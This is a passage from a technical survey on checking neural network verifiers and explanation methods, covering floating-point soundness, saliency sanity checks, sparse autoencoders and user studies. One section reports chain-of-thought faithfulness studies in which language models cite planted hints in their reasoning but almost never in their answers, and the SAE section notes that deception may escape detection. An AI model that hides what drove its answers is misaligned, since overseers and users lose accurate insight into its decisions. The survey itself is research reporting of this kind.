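| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright | 0 |

These numbers include both false proofs and answers of "violated" that came without a valid counterexample. Such answers seem to explain most of Agate's 955 penalties. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it returned. Agate received 661 penalties on safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers, in which 662 properties are false.

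NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. It received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP, where it correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties and refuted 573 of the 662 false ones. That leaves 28 true properties and 89 false ones, so at least 58 of the 86 penalties concern false properties. For those, NeuralSAT either claimed a proof or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the published totals do not show which. The difference matters because a false proof hides a problem that the user would still be warned about if only the counterexample were missing or invalid.

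NeuralSAT solved 89% of the safeNLP instances, but penalties for 86 wrong answers brought its score down to −3,270 points, which counted as zero for the benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

The count can also miss errors, because a "proven" answer counts as correct unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. The organizers credited SobolBox with nine proofs on the image generators, one more than any other verifier, although its search for extreme outputs cannot prove anything.

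Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, a set of 100 networks built from random logic puzzles. Half the puzzles are known to have a solution, and the other half are known to have none. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT both answered all 100 correctly. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers for scoring in future competitions.

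### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so it cannot represent every whole number above 2^53, which is about nine quadrillion. The next number it can represent after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this gap to show that the order of addition matters:

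- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to 2^53.
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1, which is the correct result.

In the 32-bit format, the default in most machine-learning software, the same thing happens at 2^24, or about 17 million. The numbers inside a network rarely differ this much in size, but a large network adds up millions of products, and most of these additions involve some rounding.

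A verifier that ignores its own rounding errors can report a false proof. If the true minimum of h is slightly below zero but rounding lifts the computed lower bound above zero, the verifier will report "proven" although a counterexample exists.

The standard protection against rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For 2^53 + 1, this gives an interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2. Subtracting 2^53 leaves an interval from 0 to 2, which contains the correct result, 1. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for calculations on a CPU, although the program can also use a GPU. Verifiers that use an optimization program also depend on that program's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which Zombori and colleagues misled verifiers by exploiting numerical errors in such a program.

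Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the specification's limits by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the problem. For example, the network g from the introduction never exceeds 4 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a verifier could submit (0, 1.0001), where g is 4.0004. If another verifier proved that g is at most 4, the organizers might have to accept both answers.

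The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any verifier that answered "proven" loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but its answer cannot be used to penalize other verifiers.

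Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. For example, the property that g is at most 4.00005 is true, but at (0, 1), g is 4, only 0.00005 below the limit. A verifier that submits this point as a counterexample gets the same 10 points as one that proves the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. Their reference calculation also rounds, so a different computer might classify a borderline counterexample differently.

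### A valid proof about a different function

A property proved for a network in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs as a program, because the program rounds its results. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The output falls because the numerator grows by about 2.9 millionths, while rounding makes the denominator grow by about 3.8 millionths.

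Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed program can produce. Szász and colleagues proved that rounding bounds outward, which achieves theoretical soundness, does not guarantee practical soundness.

Their proof needs only a sum of fixed numbers, an operation found in every network. A GPU may split a long sum among many processing units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. A verifier computes its interval using its own order of addition.

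Suppose the verifier evaluates (2^53 − 2^53) + 1. Each step is exact, so rounding outward changes nothing and the interval contains only 1. If the deployed program evaluates (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 instead, it returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and contained both results.

Szász and colleagues proved that when an interval is computed in the order of addition that gives the lowest result, its lower bound holds for every order. The same is true of the upper bound when the order gives the highest result. But they suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and no simple rule, such as starting with the largest number, always finds the lowest and highest results.

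More advanced bounds do not help, because a verifier that uses linear bounds still has to evaluate the sum in some order when the inputs are fixed numbers. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help either, unless the deployed network also uses it.

In experiments, Szász and colleagues found that none of the leading verifiers they tested was practically sound.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the experiments used networks designed to mislead verifiers, so neither shows that most existing proofs fail in practice. Manino and colleagues tested more ordinary networks by translating small VNN-COMP networks into C programs and rerunning the counterexamples that verifiers had found. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still worked. Rounding therefore rarely changed these answers, but the test covered only refutations. The researchers had to trust the verifiers'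 original answers for properties reported as proven.

Practical soundness is easier to achieve if the deployed program always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. A verifier can then follow the same steps, and bound propagation will cover the program's actual output. But the verifier needs every detail of the calculation, and a new processor or software library could make the proof invalid.

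### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can support "proven" with a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. For the claim that g is at most 4, the certificate could consist of the split on the sign of x2 − x1 and a few multipliers:

- If x2 − x1 is negative or zero, g is 3·x1. Multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 3 gives g ≤ 3.
- If x2 − x1 is positive, g is 4·x2 − x1. Adding 4 times x2 ≤ 1 and 1 times −x1 ≤ 0 gives g ≤ 4.

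The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every allowed input and that the arithmetic is correct, regardless of how the verifier found the split or the multipliers. Because the checker can use exact fractions, the check protects against both bugs and rounding errors in the verifier.

The main drawback is size. A certificate of this kind needs multipliers for every case, so if branch and bound produces a million cases, the checker has to work through all of them. As explained earlier, such proofs probably can't be kept short in general.

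The checker must also interpret the network correctly. If it had the same average pooling error as auto_LiRPA, it could accept a valid proof about the wrong network. Even a correct checker confirms only what is true in exact arithmetic, so a certificate for the mathematical network does not guarantee the same result for the deployed program.

Several research groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have worked on producing certificates for "proven" answers. Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods work with particular verifiers and cannot check the answers of most others. VNN-COMP does not yet require these certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

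### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers analyse source code, including how it rounds numbers, so they could in principle check what certificates leave out. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The stated property is true in 450 of the programs and false in 462.

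For functions with one 32-bit input, Manino and colleagues determined the correct answers by trying all of the roughly four billion possible values. Two such inputs have about 18 quintillion combinations, too many to try in practice. For larger programs, they mostly either designed the network so that the answer followed from its construction or relied on a known counterexample.

Each verifier had up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided. About one in five definite answers was wrong, so these tools are currently a poor way to catch mistakes made by neural network verifiers.

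The software verifiers could not reliably handle more than one network layer at a time. They also lacked full support for the C mathematics library, which provides functions such as exponentials. The results of these functions can vary from one system to another. Supplying the code for them helped only slightly.

These results come mainly from the 2024 versions of the tools. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024 because of an earlier version of the benchmark, but Manino and colleagues report that its successor had a more moderate effect. They help develop ESBMC, one of the eight tools, but did not change it for the study.

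Even a perfect software verifier would prove properties only of the code it was given. Such a proof is useful for a small network on a microcontroller, where the C program may be what runs. It is less useful for a network on a GPU, where the order of addition can vary between runs.

### Replacing floating point

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of the same small step, such as 1/256. Adding these numbers is integer addition, so the result is exact and does not depend on the order of addition, provided the sum stays within the available range. Multiplication may require rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds. Szász and colleagues therefore mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification.

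Fixed-point arithmetic covers a narrower range of numbers than floating-point arithmetic. With 16 bits and a step of 1/256, a program can represent only values from −128 to just under 128. A smaller step gives more precision but reduces the range. Developers also have to round the trained weights to the nearest step, which changes the network and may make it less accurate. They then have to verify the rounded network, because a proof about the original doesn't apply to it.

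## Controlled tests of explanation methods

Explanations are harder to test than verifiers, which hidden counterexamples can show to be unsound. Usually nobody knows in advance why a trained network produces its outputs, and a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one. Researchers therefore set up tests in which they know something about the right explanation, for example that it should change when the network does.

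### Explanations of randomized networks

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, displayed as a picture that highlights the highest-scoring pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether such maps depend on the network's trained weights. They replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights cannot recognize anything, so a map that stays the same does not show what the trained network learned.

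The tests used Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and on pictures of clothing. Plain gradients, which score each pixel by the slope of the output, changed as they should when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the input. Its maps hardly changed on any of the networks, even with every layer random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a network.

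Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value gave a mixed result. In the model w1·x1 + w2·x2, if the first pixel is black (0) and the second is white (1), the scores are 0 and w2. Changing w2 from 3 to −2 changes the second score, but the first stays 0 whatever the weights. A white digit on a black background therefore keeps its shape in the map. In the experiment with Inception v3, the signed scores lost almost all correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were random, yet a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map.

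Later work showed that this test can be unfair. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of categories. With both guided backpropagation and plain gradients, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both halves, so guided backpropagation passed the test on these images.

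*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that noise does extremely well on these checks, because two independent noise maps have nothing in common. A faithful method may do worse than noise. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the grass around a golf ball, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on the grass. A faithful method should therefore give the grass a score near zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized, and the check penalizes that similarity. Binder and colleagues also blurred patches of images to test whether the regions each method ranked highest affected the output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients on this test, although partly blurred photographs are unlike anything the network saw in training.

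Randomization can still expose a method that ignores the network, but passing the test proves little, because maps of random noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless treats low similarity after randomization as a sign that its maps show what the model detects.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

The same test has become important for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a widely used tool of mechanistic interpretability. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations (the values that its neurons output). An SAE is a separate network that tries to recover these directions:

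- An encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list z of numbers called latents, most of which are zero.
- A decoder rebuilds x as z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …, where dj is the direction that belongs to latent j.
- Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt x plus a penalty, for example λ·(z1 + z2 + …). A larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

Suppose there are two neurons and three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 2 times the third direction, and also 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2λ for the one-direction solution and 2.8λ for the two-direction solution, so training favors explaining the activations by one concept rather than two.

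Researchers must then work out what each latent represents. In the usual automated procedure, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description, such as "expressions of future deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. If the predictions are accurate, the latent gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Although the random copies can't do anything useful with language, their SAEs got interpretability scores close to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. When the researchers fed a model fresh random numbers for every word, the scores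 fell to about chance.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because it responds similarly to the same word each time. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about days. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

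They therefore conclude that the score is not enough evidence of learned computation, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a model trained on chess games than from a random one. Chess may be a better test because useful concepts, such as an attack on two pieces at once, don't correspond to single words in the input.

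### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They used mainly Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and trained SAEs with 73,728 latents. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. A third, "soft-frozen" version allowed each direction to move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

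The randomized SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones on three standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict when latents are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well one latent identifies a concept, such as a language or profession | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly changing latents edits a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French.

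However, the soft-frozen SAE, which came closest to full training overall, can still learn a good deal about the model's real features, so it is much less random than it sounds. Let r be a direction's random starting point and f any direction at right angles to it. The combination 0.8·r + 0.6·f stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

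Keeping the decoder directions completely fixed is a fairer comparison, and it lowers performance more clearly. The share of variation in the activations that the SAE could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the fact-editing score fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. In at least one setting, the score for identifying concepts was 0.70 whether or not the decoder was fixed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. Their results therefore discredit the concept test more than the editing test.

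### Tests with a known right answer

A photograph's label doesn't show how a network chose that label. A network may recognize a bird partly from the sky behind it, so an attribution that highlights the sky isn't necessarily wrong. To get around this, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses images of circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds, with different backgrounds for training and testing. The paper assumes that the network will then rely on the shape. This is reasonable, but a network might distinguish triangles by one corner, and a correct map of that corner would lose points for leaving out the rest of the triangle.

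In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built one linear and three nonlinear image tasks of this kind. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, describes the images as Tetris-like shapes against background noise, with the shape's pixels counted as the correct answer. Clark and colleagues found that popular attribution methods often did not significantly outperform random scores or edge detectors.

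This poor result depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a medical scanner makes some images brighter than others. One pixel shows tissue plus the extra brightness, and a background pixel shows only the extra brightness. A good model will subtract the background pixel's value from the tissue pixel's. The background pixel has no statistical connection to the diagnosis, so Clark and colleagues would count a high score for it as a false positive. But the model uses that pixel, and changing it alone would change the output, so the score is right about the model even though it is wrong about the disease.

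Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *XAI-Units* by setting some networks' weights by hand, so that they know the mechanism as well as the data. Each network has one property that might cause an attribution method to fail. For example, a heart rate of zero is very informative about a patient, but a method that multiplies the slope by the input will always give it a score of zero. In another network, some inputs add the same amount to every label's score. They can't affect which label the network chooses, so a method that gives them large scores is wrong. The benchmark also helped Lee and colleagues find a discrepancy in a popular library's implementation of an attribution method, which would be hard to notice on a network whose mechanism is unknown.

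In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) derive the correct explanation from a trained network's behaviour. They remove one part of the input, such as the wings of a computer-generated bird, and measure how far the output falls. Because the images are artificial, removing a part doesn't leave a hole or blur that could confuse the network. They extend the test from colour images to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine widely used explanation methods they tested.

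Removing one part at a time also favours some definitions of importance over others. For the small network g(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 4·ReLU(x2 − x1) at (1, 1), setting x1 to 0 raises the output from 3 to 4, so the importance of x1 is −1. Setting x2 to 0 leaves the output at 3, so its importance is 0. The Shapley values, also with 0 as the reference point, are 1 and 2. They are calculated correctly but would score badly on this benchmark because they average over both orders in which the features can be added. A low score shows that a method did not measure the effect of removing one part, which matters only if the user cares about that effect.

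### Sparse autoencoders on known features

SAEs are easier to score this way because they are supposed to recover particular directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at a time. When every direction was equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three others recovered almost none, although they reconstructed about two thirds of the variation in the activations. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language models, the best type recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

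So an SAE can rebuild activations well using the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because the features in their test occur independently and real ones do not. But their test may be harder than reality in one respect, because it fits 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions. A typical direction then has a cosine similarity of more than 0.3 to its nearest neighbour, which makes the two difficult to tell apart.

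In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, where the corresponding overlap is about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar overlap if it represented a billion features. Their features are also related to one another. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. No type of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must rebuild the activations from small groups of latents as well as from all of them, found the best features but rebuilt the activations relatively poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs rebuilt the activations well but were bad at finding features.

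Both benchmarks assume that concepts are directions that add up. If SAEs perform poorly even when this holds, their problems can't come only from language models having a different structure. But a high score on artificial features would not show that a language model represents concepts this way.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, to see whether the tests used on real language models can detect a better SAE. Two of the six delete latents linked to one concept. One measures whether only that concept is affected, and the other measures whether a classifier loses an unwanted bias. When many latents were deleted, both tests gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. Chanin advises against using either.

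The most reliable test checks how well a few latents identify a concept, using 113 datasets instead of the original five. Even this test separated SAEs of the same type poorly. On several other tests, retraining with a different random seed changed which variant ranked first. For the older version of the concept test, with five datasets and one latent, Chanin treated a difference between two single runs as real only if it was at least about 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues' comparison found a slightly smaller gap, 0.72 versus 0.69, so the older test may be too noisy to show whether training helped.

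### Changing the explanation but not the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues showing that people can manipulate saliency maps. A model's owner has even more freedom to do so, because the owner can change the model itself.

If x2 is a copy of x1 in all available data, the formulas x1, x2 and 5·x1 − 4·x2 give the same prediction in every real case. But their slopes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4), so a method based on slopes will attribute the prediction to the first feature, the second, or both with opposite signs. If x1 is a characteristic that the law forbids a lender to use, the lender can switch from the first formula to the second and make exactly the same decisions. The explanation will then include only x2. This is correct for the new formula, but it would mislead a regulator who took it to mean that the decisions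 had become fair.

Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, so a change of this kind would normally alter a few predictions. The possibility of manipulation does not show that explanations mislead people when nobody is trying to deceive them. An auditor with access to the model can also test a made-up input where the features differ, such as (1, 0), for which the three formulas give 1, 0 and 5. An auditor who receives only the explanations and the predictions on real data cannot run this test.

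### How often explanations agree

When no right answer is known, researchers can at least compare methods. They can count how many of the five highest-scoring features two methods share, and check whether both methods give the features the same order and signs. Lee and colleagues report that practitioners often get contradictory scores for the same model, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem.

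Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. At (0.5, 1), the slope of g is −1 for x1 and 4 for x2. The Shapley values, with missing features set to 0, are 0.5 and 3. Both methods rank x2 first, but they give x1 opposite signs. The slope is negative because a small increase in x1 would lower the output. The Shapley value is positive because it averages two effects: x1 raises the output by 1.5 if it is added before x2 and lowers it by 0.5 if it is added after. A user who reads either number as "the effect of x1" will be confused by the other.

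Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are correct. Two methods that both highlight edges in an image will agree even if neither depends on what the network computes. Similarly, two verifiers gave the same false proofs because they shared a faulty library.

Mechanistic explanations can also disagree. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave contradictory accounts of the same model. This conflict is harder to excuse than one between a slope and a Shapley value, because both teams claimed to describe the steps the network carries out. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, a researcher can't assume that it is a basic unit of the model's computation,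 even if its description is accurate.

### Comparing interpretability tools with simple baselines

Researchers can also evaluate an explanation method by using it for a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests from a language model's activations. They could look for SAE latents that are active on such requests. The simple alternative is a probe, a single weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. If the SAE has isolated the right concept, it should do at least as well as the probe, particularly when few labelled examples are available.

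The simple methods have mostly done better so far. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than probes. Korznikov and colleagues cite two more negative results on practical tasks from the same year, by Wu and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

A probe has two advantages over an SAE. It can use everything in the activations, whereas an SAE that reconstructs 85% of the variation loses the other 15%. The probe's weights are also fitted to the task, while the SAE is trained without reference to any particular task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same weakness in SAEs on their artificial data, so it can appear even when every concept is a direction.

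SAEs have done better in at least one comparison. Makelov (2024) found that, on a small, well-studied language task, SAE features steered a model as well as features built with labelled data. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general.

The stronger defence of SAEs is that they are suited to discovering concepts, not detecting known ones. To train a probe, a researcher has to decide what to look for and collect examples. An SAE can find a concept that nobody thought of, and a researcher can then train a probe for it. SAEs' worse performance than probes on known concepts is not evidence against this use. But it is evidence against the claim that SAEs have found the units in which a model represents its concepts, since the right units should make those concepts easy to detect.

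A probe's success shows that the activations contain information about harmful requests. It does not explain the model, which may not use that information to produce its responses.

All these tools work on larger networks than verifiers can handle. Korznikov and colleagues note that researchers have trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In contrast, the best verifier often failed on even the tiny vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026. But an SAE gives no guarantee. If no latent for deception is active, the model may still be deceiving someone, because the SAE may have missed the relevant direction.

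### Whether written reasoning mentions a decisive hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not explain how they reached the answer. Researchers test this by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model mentions it. A model can also change its answer by chance, so a careful test has to repeat each question or measure how often answers change without a hint.

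*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three of them mentioned the hints far more often in their reasoning than in the answers that followed:

| Model | Mentions in the reasoning | Mentions in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A developer who reads the reasoning would therefore usually learn about the hint, while a user who sees only the answer almost never would. Another 2026 paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examines the same difference between reasoning and answers in open-weight models.

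The overall rate of faithfulness depends heavily on how it is measured. In the *Lie to Me* experiments, a language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of cases as faithful, while keyword matching combined with another language model gave a rate of 82.6%. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as mentioning a hint. A model might write "the expert says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then choose C for no other good reason. A keyword search will find the hint in that response, even though the response denies relying on it.

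The two methods disagreed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that tempt a model to tell people what they want to hear. This weakens another finding, that models admit to social pressure less often than to hints that involve breaking a rule, because the difference might be much smaller if the study had counted admissions differently.

Critics also question whether hints are a good test. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite omissions of this kind. One reason to think so is that a model can copy "the answer is C" without any working, but may be unable to do a task with many steps unless it writes them down, where a reader can see them. A hint test measures how often a model leaves out something it didn't need to write, so the results may reveal little about reasoning that the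 model does need to write. The test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to insert. A model that mentions every planted hint could still leave out a bias it picked up in training, and researchers would have no version of the question without that bias for comparison.

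## Experiments with people who use explanations

An explanation that passes all these tests may still be useless to the doctor or engineer who reads it. Finding out requires giving explanations to people and measuring how they use them, which few researchers do.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included some kind of human study.

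That figure is probably too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it looked for words such as "human" or "user" closely followed by words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It therefore missed abstracts that mention only a "user study", a very common name for such an experiment, or only "participants". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, searched for both terms. Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers for human studies. They acknowledge that some of these papers use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test on users may be unnecessary.

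*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed a narrower sample, the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only about one in five tested the method on users, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error in their search would raise their figure only to 7%, but the share with user tests in this sample is almost three times that.

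Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers with a human study, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students, although the intended users were often professionals such as pilots or doctors. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

### Predicting what a model will do

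*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used a stricter test. An explanation that helps people understand a model should make them better at predicting its outputs.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied examples of a network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. Then they saw the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Because the network was wrong on half of the test inputs, students could not succeed just by working out the right answer. In a second version of the test, they saw an input, its output and an explanation, and predicted the network's output for an altered input.

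Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped anywhere:

- LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour near one input. On the income data it raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 20 points.
- A prototype method compares the input with a similar known example. On altered inputs it raised accuracy by about 10 points from 63%, with an interval of 1 to 18.

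Even these results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance even if no method worked. A second look at the same examples might also have helped the students a little. But the samples were small, so the other methods may have useful effects that the experiment missed.

A method called Anchor looks for a few words that make the same label very likely as long as they are present. It explained one review's positive label by the single word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" in its place, so the explanation no longer applied, and the label changed. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers predicted this change. Likewise, the sufficient explanations described earlier don't show what happens when their features change, even if a verifier has proven them.

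The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, but these ratings did not predict their accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A combination of several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. Asking people to rate an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

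In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch the prediction and the explanation change. With or without explanations, they did only slightly better than guessing at predicting the model's output. This was true even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word. Those weights describe the model's computation exactly, so unfaithful explanations probably weren't the cause. People may find it hard to remember many weights and add them up.

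Some newer experiments replace most of the human participants with a language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests explanations that language models give of their own answers. Another language model uses the explanations to predict the first model's behavior, and people repeat part of the test to check the results. This is much cheaper, but a language model may get more out of a long explanation than a busy person would.

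### Deciding whether to accept advice

Most users of an AI system can see its output, so they have to decide whether to follow it rather than predict what it will be. Over-reliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes over-reliance as the most common problem found in empirical studies.

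Researchers can measure both by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice and again afterwards. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes models of reliance based on such case-by-case comparisons of decisions with and without AI support.

In an invented example, a person and a program each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They give the same answer to 60, and 50 of those answers are right. On the other 40, the program is right 25 times and the person 15 times. The person alone would therefore get 65 right, and the program alone would get 75. The table shows what might happen when the person sees the program's advice.

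| | Advice only | Advice with persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the program's answer when it is right | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Switches to the program's answer when it is wrong | 6 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Correct final answers | 74 | 74 |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but over-reliance rises from 40% to 73%. If the program were later used on a kind of case it often got wrong, the person with explanations would make more mistakes.

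People who commit to an answer before seeing advice may be less willing to change their minds. Researchers can avoid this by comparing separate groups with and without advice, but then they don't know what each person would have answered alone.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI support, people who saw predictions, and people who saw predictions with explanations. Seeing predictions generally improved accuracy, but the evidence on whether explanations improved it further was inconclusive. Without the group that saw only predictions, the researchers would have credited the explanations with the benefit of the predictions.

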